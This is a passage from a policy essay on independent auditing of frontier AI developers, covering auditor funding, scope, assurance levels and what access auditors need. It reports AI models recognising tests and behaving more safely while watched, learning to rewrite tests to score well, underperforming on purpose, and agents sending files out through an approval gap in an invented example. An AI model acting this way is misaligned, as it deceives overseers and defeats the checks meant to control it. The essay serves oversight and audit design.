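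METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which leaves open whether it takes money from their investors. Even if Bass is right about the money, the conflict is weaker than Accenture's, because a donor would have to care how an audit affected the value of a foundation's shares, and METR would have to adjust its findings to please that donor. But readers can't judge how serious the conflict is without knowing who the large donors are and what they own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and for a non-profit that should include large donors' holdings in AI companies.

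### Pooled funds, public money and a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the auditors. Each AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and auditors who worked with only one company would have to rotate.

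This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design, because it takes both the choice and the payment of the auditor away from the company. Its weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. They could stop contributing after a run of bad reports, and a developer that never joined would save money and avoid scrutiny. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money, so the developers' industry body would also help set up the rules.

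A publicly funded auditor doesn't need to win a developer's business. The UK AI Security Institute is funded this way, but the release of GPT-5.5 showed that public money doesn't guarantee it access. A government may also want its AI companies to grow quickly, and it can cut the funding of an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

A levy would make the companies' contributions compulsory, perhaps at a rate like the one Koivula and Tlaie suggest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, already covers most of its costs with fees on those banks. But a levy can go wrong if companies can choose who collects it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for being more lenient. If AI developers could pick among several licensed verifiers,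 the verifiers might compete for them by being lenient.

A levy combined with selection by an outside body looks like the best of these options, because no developer could punish an auditor by withholding money or hiring someone else. This arrangement needs a law, and until there is one, a voluntary pool seems better than direct payment.

### Money and staff in 2026

The auditors have grown quickly but remain small. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. CNBC, which reports these figures, contrasts the auditors with developers that have raised tens of billions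 of dollars and employ thousands of people.

METR is now limited more by hiring than by money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The six researchers it has placed at Anthropic equal more than a tenth of its full-time staff. A fund or a levy would make auditors more independent, but it wouldn't quickly produce more of them.

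The shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and it would be difficult to staff an auditor only with people who had never worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move from developers to auditors or the reverse, but long ones would shrink an already small pool of staff. It may be more practical to require auditors to sell their shares in developers where they can, and to keep them off audits of their former employers for a while.

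### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedded evaluators need. Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity, and their organisations would benefit if developers accepted the conditions.

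| What the letter asks for | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence.** The auditor has full editorial control and discloses conflicts. No developer owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or pays it according to its findings. | Fails, because of the other business | Largely meets it; takes no fee, but questions about donors remain |
| **Several auditors.** They cover different risks and may say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. | Anthropic may add other auditors, and has | The same |
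| **Transparency.** The auditor can speak to the board and publish its methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons. | Unclear; Anthropic said in September that no reporting standards existed | Largely meets it; Anthropic can't block publication but can ask for some removals |
| **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits, and the auditor's funding must survive an unflattering report. | Weak; Anthropic controls the fee and much other business | Strong on funding, because donors provide it |
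| **Access.** The auditor sees what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and others. | Promised, "comparable to an employee's" | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |

The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture's fee could meet the first condition if Accenture had no other business with Anthropic. The fourth condition is harder to meet when the developer pays. Anthropic would have to either commit the fee for several years and give up the right to cancel it after a bad report, or pay it into a fund that someone else controls.

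METR's redaction terms are slightly worse than those requested in the letter. UA.News reports that Anthropic may ask for the removal of material covered by attorney-client privilege, which isn't among the letter's reasons for redaction. A company could abuse this by sending awkward documents through its lawyers, although METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agreed with the removal. METR was the only auditor at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access when the company announced these terms. Accenture, which Anthropic had named first, therefore either had less access or hadn't yet started.

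The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such conditions into agreed terms, and lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says the standard covers whether auditors get enough access and resources. SecureBio applies this by testing unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one customers will get, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It has also published reports on such tests separately from the developer.

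All three adopters are auditors. They can turn down work on terms worse than AEF-1's, but AEF-1 binds a developer only if a contract includes it. Developers can still insist on strict limits. SecureBio's own work at Anthropic, for example, is at the lowest of the three levels, where auditors carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

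## Who sets the scope, and how to write one

The scope of an audit is the set of questions, models, dates, systems and practices it covers. Whoever writes the scope decides which problems the auditor could find, so even an auditor with its own funding and full control of its report can still achieve little if it is given only questions unlikely to reveal problems. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on interviews and existing evaluation reports, lists six things that an auditor should describe and justify in print: its identity, the scope of the audit, its methods, its access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review.

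### Naming the claim

An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our internal agents are safe" is too vague, because no single finding would refute it. "Someone reviews every action by an internal agent within an hour" is better, because the auditor can look for an action that nobody reviewed. Before work starts, the auditor and the developer should both be able to describe a result that would refute the claim.

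Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the auditor try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Apollo addresses only the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but the method suits most other risks. A developer could avoid scrutiny of a subject by making no claim about it, so the auditor should be able to add claims of its own.

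It also helps to decide who will use the audit's answer. A board that must decide next month whether to release a model needs a claim about that model and its safeguards, while an insurer that covers the company for a year needs claims about how the company handles all its models.

### Fixing the models, dates, systems and practices

The scope should identify each model by its checkpoint, tools, standing instructions and filters. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly recommends that outside assessors disclose the system they tested, its tools and test software, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. Most of this should be written into the scope before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance,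 as scientists do when they preregister a study, so that nobody can later change them to suit the findings.

If the claim is about the company's conduct, the scope needs to specify a period of time as well as a checkpoint. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but testers who examine only the product released in June cannot find a problem that occurred during a training run in March.

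The choice of practices affects the cost of the audit and how long its results stay useful. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls, logging and monitoring) and of governance. It covers a company's own audit staff, but most of the comparison also applies to outside auditors. Results about models become outdated fastest, because new models and new ways around their safeguards keep appearing. Model audits also need the scarcest specialists and are the most likely to delay a release. Governance changes slowly and costs less to audit, so a small budget goes further there, but an auditor who looks only at governance learns nothing about what the models can do.

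Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to downgrade or withdraw the finding when those conditions change. The scope can name these conditions from the start. For example, a finding about a coding agent might lapse if the company gives the agent access to the internet.

### Choosing an assurance level

Two audits of the same claim can deserve very different amounts of trust, for example, if one auditor spent three weeks on it and took the company's word for most facts. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

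| Level | What it covers | Time and estimated cost | What it can support | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the company decisions directly related to it | Typically a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests revealed no dangerous abilities; the documents show no glaring gaps | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems |
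| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Months; about $1 million or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
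| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, on the assumption that it may try to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to a limit, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supplies; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on attestations, the company's formal statements that certain facts are true. An AAL-2 auditor uses documents as a guide but bases its conclusions on direct evidence. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the tested model is the one in use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

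That assumption weakens at AAL-3, where the auditor may look into any area of concern and monitors the company continuously. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to stop at AAL-1, given what Anthropic plans to spend on Accenture's evaluation, but staff and access are harder to obtain than money.

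One audit can use more than one level. A company's claim that nobody can release a model without the safety team's approval may warrant AAL-2, while an attestation can be enough for the size of that team. The report should then give the level beside each conclusion, because a single level for the whole audit would mislead readers about one of the claims.

### Listing the exclusions

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor left out and why, for instance because it lacked resources, a matter did not apply, or the company denied access. Few people will worry if an auditor skipped biological risks because a specialist had tested them a month earlier, but readers should trust the conclusion less if the company refused to provide the training logs.

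Financial auditors already have rules for limits on scope. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. Brundage and colleagues cite this standard when they argue that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. Under a related standard, number 210, an auditor should not normally accept the work as an audit if management's limits would leave the auditor unable to give an opinion. AI auditors could likewise turn down any scope whose exclusions leave the main claim untested.

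An important exclusion belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion it affects, because journalists and customers will quote that sentence and may never read an appendix.

### Allowing the auditor to widen the scope

Auditors often learn what matters only after they have started. Brundage and colleagues think they should be free to adjust the scope as they go, with quick mediation by someone independent if the company objects. Unless the contract provides for this, the company can refuse simply by pointing to the original terms. A suitable clause might read:

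"If the auditor finds evidence that a system or practice outside this scope bears on the claim, the auditor may add it to the scope by written notice. The company may object within five working days, on the grounds listed in this agreement. The auditor will report any addition that did not go ahead, and the ground for the objection."

Requiring additions to the scope to bear on the claim being audited protects the company from an open-ended search. The contract should also extend the deadline and the budget when the scope grows. Otherwise the auditor would have to drop something else to examine a newly added system, and the company may be able to guess what will be dropped.

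### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Larkfield claims, "No AI agent running inside our company can send data to an outside address without a person's approval." The company, the audits and all the figures here are invented.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One checkpoint of the coding assistant | Every model that runs with tools inside the company, from a list that the auditor checks against other records |
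| Dates | Three weeks in March | Records from January to March; the audit takes four months |
| Systems | A test copy of the coding tools | The live coding tools, the approval system and network records |
| Practices | None | How staff approve transfers, and who can grant exemptions |
| Level | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
| Exclusions | All other models and all live records, because of limited time | The contents of customers' files, for privacy |
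| Widening | No provision | The auditor may add anything that bears on the claim |

Under the narrow scope, the auditor gives the assistant 400 typical coding tasks, and no data leaves without approval. The auditor may conclude that "In 400 tasks in a test environment, this checkpoint sent no data out without approval." But if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is 0.75% for 400 tasks. If Larkfield's agents carry out 50,000 similar tasks a day, up to 375 of them could end in an unapproved transfer. The auditor also can't use this result to draw conclusions about Larkfield's other models or the live system.

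Under the broad scope, the auditor sees in the network records transfers from a model missing from Larkfield's list. The model is an unfinished checkpoint in a training run. The auditor uses the widening clause to add the training systems and finds that an exemption for software downloads let agents send out nine files without approval. The auditor may conclude: "The claim is false. Approval worked in the coding tools we sampled, but agents in one training run sent out nine files through an exemption."

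If the auditor had found no such transfers, it could have said that the approval rule held in the systems and months it sampled, but not that Larkfield had no hidden systems, because an AAL-2 audit can't rule that out. Larkfield could still have quoted this accurate but narrow report as though it supported the whole claim.

### The Frontier Risk Report: companies instead of releases

Auditors usually start from a product and its release date. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) instead describes a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR published the pilot, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026.

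Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their internal models. All four also shared details of how they used and monitored AI, and non-public information about what those models could do and how fast their AI was progressing.

METR had an extra source of evidence about Anthropic because a METR researcher had worked inside the company and tested its monitoring of agents. METR says an Anthropic employee had started that project separately.

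METR next wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. It sent them a draft for their information a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could withhold a good deal along the way:

- Each could leave silently, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.
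- METR noted a company's redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR also held some things back itself. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose, both to the auditor and to the public. Standards for disclosure to the auditor matter more, because an auditor can tell readers that it agreed to remove something but can't warn them about a document it never knew existed.

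The exercise also shows that an audit's breadth and depth don't always rise together, though the assurance levels suggest they should. It covered whole companies, which is typical of AAL-2 or above, but it relied partly on the companies' own statements, which is typical of AAL-1. One such statement was that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls periodic assessment of companies "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. METR wrote this for its donors, but periodic assessment does have a practical advantage, since its timetable doesn't depend on a launch date.

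If an audit covers a fixed window, a model finished the day after the window closes may go unexamined until the next round. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so even an audit every six months could miss one. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

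### Who should decide

#### The developer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) presents the developers' case. The Forum's members bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. The Forum argues that the developers' own teams know the models best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous work securely, and that assessors should receive only the sensitive information they need because it can leak. A check of the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may also need independent tests. The Forum accepts that outsiders who choose their own methods can find risks that the company's tests miss.

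This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but it is partly circular, because the developer decides that a model is far from the threshold and, on that basis, that it needs less checking. If the developer has misjudged the model, a light check of the developer's tests may repeat the mistake. The Forum's report also doesn't cover broader auditing of companies, where a developer has more opportunity to leave out an awkward system.

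The developer should be able to veto part of a scope only on grounds listed in the contract. Reasonable grounds include the security of model weights, customers' privacy, and legal limits on who may see certain information. Embarrassment and the developer's opinion that something is irrelevant should not be on the list. The developer should give its reason in writing, the auditor should publish the type of reason, and an independent mediator should settle disputes. Changing how the auditor gets access to the material is often enough to address a valid objection. For example, one member of the audit team might read a security document on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

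#### The auditor

The UK AI Security Institute argues that independent evaluators are valuable partly because they have no conflicts of interest when choosing which risks to examine. An outside auditor has less reason than the company to avoid an awkward subject.

Auditors tend to focus on the risks they already know how to assess. A company that invited only METR, for example, might never face hard questions about biology. Brundage and colleagues warn that people easily end up auditing what is easiest to examine instead of what is riskiest. An auditor that sets its own scope should therefore publish its reasons, say which subjects it lacks the skills to cover, and bring in specialists for the important ones.

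The auditor and the company often negotiate the scope. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worked from seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. ITPro reports that OpenAI's November agreements give each of its four auditors a different subject. Negotiation can produce a good scope, but the company has more bargaining power.

#### A standard-setting body

A common standard would give every developer the same minimum scope. Developers could no longer look for an auditor who would accept a narrower one, and readers could compare results. The AEF-1 standard already covers the disclosure of scope and limits on access.

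The main danger is that the standard becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards traditionally take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Companies may also learn to satisfy the text of a standard without reducing the risk. Existing guidance also has large gaps. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals with automated tests and notes that it doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents or propensity evaluations. An auditor who followed only that guide would miss most of what METR examined in the Frontier Risk Report.

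Developers also try to influence the standards. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), they asked the US standards agency NIST to add separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI, and cited the Forum's own reports as a record of current practice. The request is reasonable, since methods for narrower AI miss many of the risks. But one of those reports, *Third-Party Assessments*, contains the developers' view that they should choose the timing and depth of outside work, and that view could become part of a public standard.

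A standard will stay useful for longer if it sets the goals and the minimum subjects of an audit, leaves the methods to the auditor, and has a fixed date for revision. People from outside the industry should have a real vote on the text.

#### A regulator

A regulator can impose the same questions on every company, including those that would never volunteer, and it answers to the public. But a legislature can easily set the wrong questions, or leave most of them to the developer, as Illinois did. Agencies may also lack the technical staff to write good questions, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

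A better law would list a few subjects that every audit must cover, such as models in internal use, and let an agency add others each year or after a serious incident. It would also let the auditor go beyond the list. The developer would keep its right to object on listed grounds, and the regulator could overrule objections it considered abusive.

Only the compulsory parts of this arrangement require a law. A developer and an auditor could already sign a contract that adopts a minimum standard, leaves further questions to the auditor, limits the grounds for a veto and names a mediator.

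## What access an auditor needs

Once a claim is within the scope of an audit, the auditor needs access to whatever could show that the claim is false. For some claims this is the model, and the auditor can learn more as the company gives access to more of it. For claims about what the company or its models did in the past, the auditor needs records, which no test of the model can replace.

### Access to the model

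An auditor who has only the public product can prove that a problem exists, because one successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard always works. Proving that a dangerous ability is absent is much harder. If the product doesn't explain how to make a toxin, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Limits on the number of requests can also leave the auditor with too few results. An audit of the public product also can't begin until customers are already using the model.

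A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because its safeguards block the answer. To help an auditor tell which, the developer can switch off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. If this version fails too, the model is more likely to lack the ability. The test also shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights. The auditor still needs the released product to test whether the safeguards work.

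Many companies show customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought, which can leave out important evidence. In the raw version, auditors look especially for signs that a model has recognised a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Deleting the model's speculation about tests from its reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model that recognises a test can therefore look considerably safer than it is. The researchers found this by editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary customer can't do.

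Fine-tuning a copy of the model on chosen examples can bring out an ability that the model had but didn't show, so a failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the ability is absent than a failure before it. Auditors also need to be able to fine-tune the model whenever customers can, because a customer might train away the refusals.

At about the same depth, a developer can reveal log-probabilities, which tell the auditor how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. They help with rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With log-probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of that answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

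P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This only works for wording that the auditor has thought of. The model might express the same harmful idea in thousands of other ways.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while turning an input into an output. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that go with, for example, lying or suspecting a test. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used probes and another interpretability tool on its model Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An auditor who read only the chains of thought would have missed most of it. Researchers can also suppress such a pattern, which they call steering, to see whether the model behaves worse once it no longer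 seems to suspect a test. Anthropic did this with two models and saw some kinds of bad behaviour increase. Probes make mistakes, so their results need support from other evidence.

An auditor can do much of this through an interface, without holding a copy of the weights. Direct access mainly lets the auditor use methods that the interface doesn't support.

Earlier checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. If a model begins to mislead its graders between two checkpoints in March, the auditor knows which weeks of training to examine. To explain the change, the auditor will also have to look at how the company trained the model during those weeks.

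### Access to records

Training data shows what a model could have learned. A company might tell the auditor only which dangerous topics it included or left out. It could go further by saying how much dangerous material it found, estimating how much got past its filters, or letting the auditor search the data under supervision. The auditor can then test for abilities the model is likely to have, and check whether the test questions were in the training data.

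An auditor also needs the reward records from reinforcement learning, which consist of the scoring rules, the model's attempts at tasks and the scores. A program, a person or another model scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer scores a coding model by whether its program passes a set of tests, and the model learns to rewrite the tests. An auditor may notice this quickly by reading a few hundred of the highest-scoring attempts, but would probably never discover it from the written training policy alone.

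Transcripts of internal use show what the company's own agents did. They are most useful when the auditor can also access the monitoring system and compare what happened with what the company noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researcher at Anthropic spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the monitoring of internal agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. A tester who only queried checkpoints through an interface couldn't have found them.

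An auditor can use code, documents and internal messages to check whether the company does what it says. The code can reveal that a filter described in a policy was never switched on for one group of users. Approval emails, request tickets and board minutes can show who agreed to a release, when, and over whose objections. Brundage and colleagues add that to judge how far to trust documents, an auditor needs to know how staff produce them and what incentives the writers had.

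### Matching the evidence to the claim

An auditor rarely needs access to everything. The table lists some common claims, the least evidence that could reasonably support each one, and the doubt that would remain even with that evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X" | A version without filters or refusals; raw chains of thought; fine-tuning; realistic tools; activations if the model may be holding back | Someone may find a better way to bring the ability out |
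| "The safeguards stop X" | The exact released configuration; a version with the filters off, for comparison; the filters' decisions; confirmation that customers get this configuration | New attacks; later changes to the settings |
| "The model behaves the same outside tests" | Raw chains of thought; activations; the ability to steer the model; transcripts of real use | Probes and other tools can miss things |
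| "Training did not reward X" | Scoring rules and code for every relevant run; scored attempts from the whole run; a list of runs checked against computing records; earlier checkpoints | Rewards that encouraged X in ways nobody recognised |
| "X has not happened in internal use" | All transcripts for the period, or a search of them that the auditor can check; system and network logs that the agents could not alter; incident reports | Activity that nobody logged; cases the search missed |
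| "The company followed its release rules" | Dated approvals, minutes and messages; interviews with the people involved | Decisions that people made without writing anything down |
| "We trained no other model above a certain size" | Full records of computing use, checked against the hardware the company has | Falsified records; hardware the auditor doesn't know about |

The evidence for the last claim is part of assurance level AAL-3, so for now most auditors have to accept the company's attestation and say that they have done so.

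### Claims about the past

Querying a model from outside shows how it behaves now, under test conditions. It can't settle whether training rewarded a particular behavior, because different training histories can produce models that give the same answers. For example, a developer might reward a model for hiding failed tests throughout March, then notice the mistake and train the habit away in April. The model released in May could pass every test for that habit, although the claim that training never rewarded it would be false. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that training rewarded a bad habit when the model had picked it up from its training text.

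Even with deeper access to the model, an auditor can't see which attempts scored well during training, because the weights hold only the combined result of all that training. The auditor might find a suspicious pattern in the activations, but would still need the reward records to say where it came from.

Querying the model is an equally weak way to check a claim that X has not happened in internal use. As in the Larkfield example, even if tests find no cases, many could still have occurred if agents carried out enough tasks. The internal agents may also have had permissions that the test version lacked. Asking the model whether X happened does not help, because it normally has no memory of its other sessions.

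An auditor who has the transcripts can still miss X by reading too few of them. If 10 transcripts out of a million contain X, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The auditor therefore has to search the whole collection with software and estimate how much the software misses, for example by planting known cases and counting how many it finds. Even then, if the company kept transcripts from its coding tools but deleted those from its training runs, the auditor can only say that X didn't happen in the coding tools.

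### Three proposals for how much access to give

Researchers broadly agree that auditors need more than the model's answers, but disagree about what else they need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of outside assessments, and treats the depth of access as a central difficulty. Three proposals have tried to organize the subject.

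#### Access levels for the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper on dangerous capabilities, propose an access level for each of the Code's three standards of "appropriate" access. (The levels are separate from the four assurance levels, despite the similar abbreviations.)

- **AL1, best practice.** The auditor can query the model before release, including earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read its chain of thought and switch the filters on and off. The company describes its safeguards and the standing instructions, and gives an outline of the training topics. This might be enough for a minor update.
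- **AL2, the state of the art.** The auditor can also fine-tune the model, change how it selects tokens, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses. The company explains in detail how it ran its own tests. This would suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- **AL3, more innovative.** The auditor gets full access to activations and to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The company also opens up the filters themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and its full internal test reports and transcripts. This would suit a very large jump in capabilities, or a release that depends on the auditor's result.

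This is the researchers' reading of the Code, and the Commission could read it differently. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. The access levels cover training data in detail but don't include reward records. The omission is understandable in a paper about what models can do, but a company could grant all of AL3 and still leave an auditor unable to check whether training rewarded deception.

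#### Apollo's argument for activations now

Apollo Research argued in May that auditors testing for deception already need access to a model's activations and raw chains of thought, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Companies should provide activations by default when there is reasonable suspicion that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. If a company steers its models during its own safety tests, outside auditors should be able to do the same.

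Charnock and colleagues place full access to activations beyond the state of the art because, as of January, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed frontier model. Apollo judges the state of the art by what developers' own evaluators do. The Code's definition seems to support Apollo's view, since it refers to the forefront of research and technology, and Anthropic's published work on activations is part of that forefront whether or not outsiders can repeat it. Apollo tests models for deception, so it would benefit if its view were adopted, but its figures on unspoken awareness are still a good reason to distrust a clean result based on chains of thought alone.

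Apollo's position is based on a general rule of parity, under which outside auditors get whatever the company's own evaluators used. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the same for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access like an employee's. Parity is easy to explain and hard for a company to argue against, but it doesn't cover material the company's own evaluators never used, such as the reward records if nobody on the internal safety team has looked at them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues partly address this by adding that auditors should receive anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share.

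#### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the security risks of giving third parties access to frontier AI in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper's Access-Risk Matrix rates kinds of access against risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental leaks and stolen logins. A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means that it helps only a little.

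Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation data as the least risky. But even these have high ratings for specific risks. Queries can help people bypass safeguards, and evaluation results can reveal a model's known weak points if they are accidentally exposed. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and decline to define "sufficient access". A developer can therefore use their matrix to assess the risks of giving an auditor access, but not the risks of giving too little.

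#### Where they disagree

Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 but assign some items to different levels. They put raw chains of thought and the standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. If a developer promises "AL1 access", it and the auditor could honestly disagree about whether withholding the chain of thought is a breach. It's safer for a contract to list each item than to name a level.

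Researchers disagree more about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it at AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues count it as write access to the model's internals, their riskiest category. The risk depends largely on whether the auditor can change the live model. Someone who can could plant a hidden flaw that affects every customer. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy on the company's servers can't do that, and the company can shut the copy down after the tests. Until then, the copy may still be dangerous, because it might help with an attack that the released model would refuse to assist.

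The proposals also leave open whether one kind of access can make up for another. Charnock and colleagues think it generally can't. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. In a fairness audit of 1,650 small models, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four openly available language models, most of the benefit of deeper access came with the first hidden layer the auditor could see. For kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, even deeper access didn't always help, but more computing power did.

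The exact trade-offs won't carry over to real audits, because most of these models were far smaller than frontier models and the simulated auditors could learn from known right answers, which real auditors seldom have. The experiments do show that an auditor who can't get activations should consider asking for a larger testing budget, at least if the company isn't likely to falsify its answers. But more queries may not be enough when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Goyal and colleagues also cite a contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed.

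### The developers' objections

Developers worry that deep access could let someone steal model weights, expose trade secrets or reveal customers' private data. They also worry that an auditor who also works for a rival could share one company's knowledge with the other.

Hurel and colleagues describe several real incidents. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the data centres that train the company's AI. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy large amounts of its customers' data. In none of these incidents did an auditor steal a closed frontier model, although companies don't make every incident public. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but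 Meta had given the researchers the weights, and an auditor of a closed model almost never needs to take those away.

The concern that access could expose trade secrets is harder to dismiss. Researchers have worked out parts of a commercial model's internal design from log-probabilities alone. Training data and reward records are even more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them how to build a better model without stealing the model itself. An embedded evaluator may also overhear plans unrelated to the audit.

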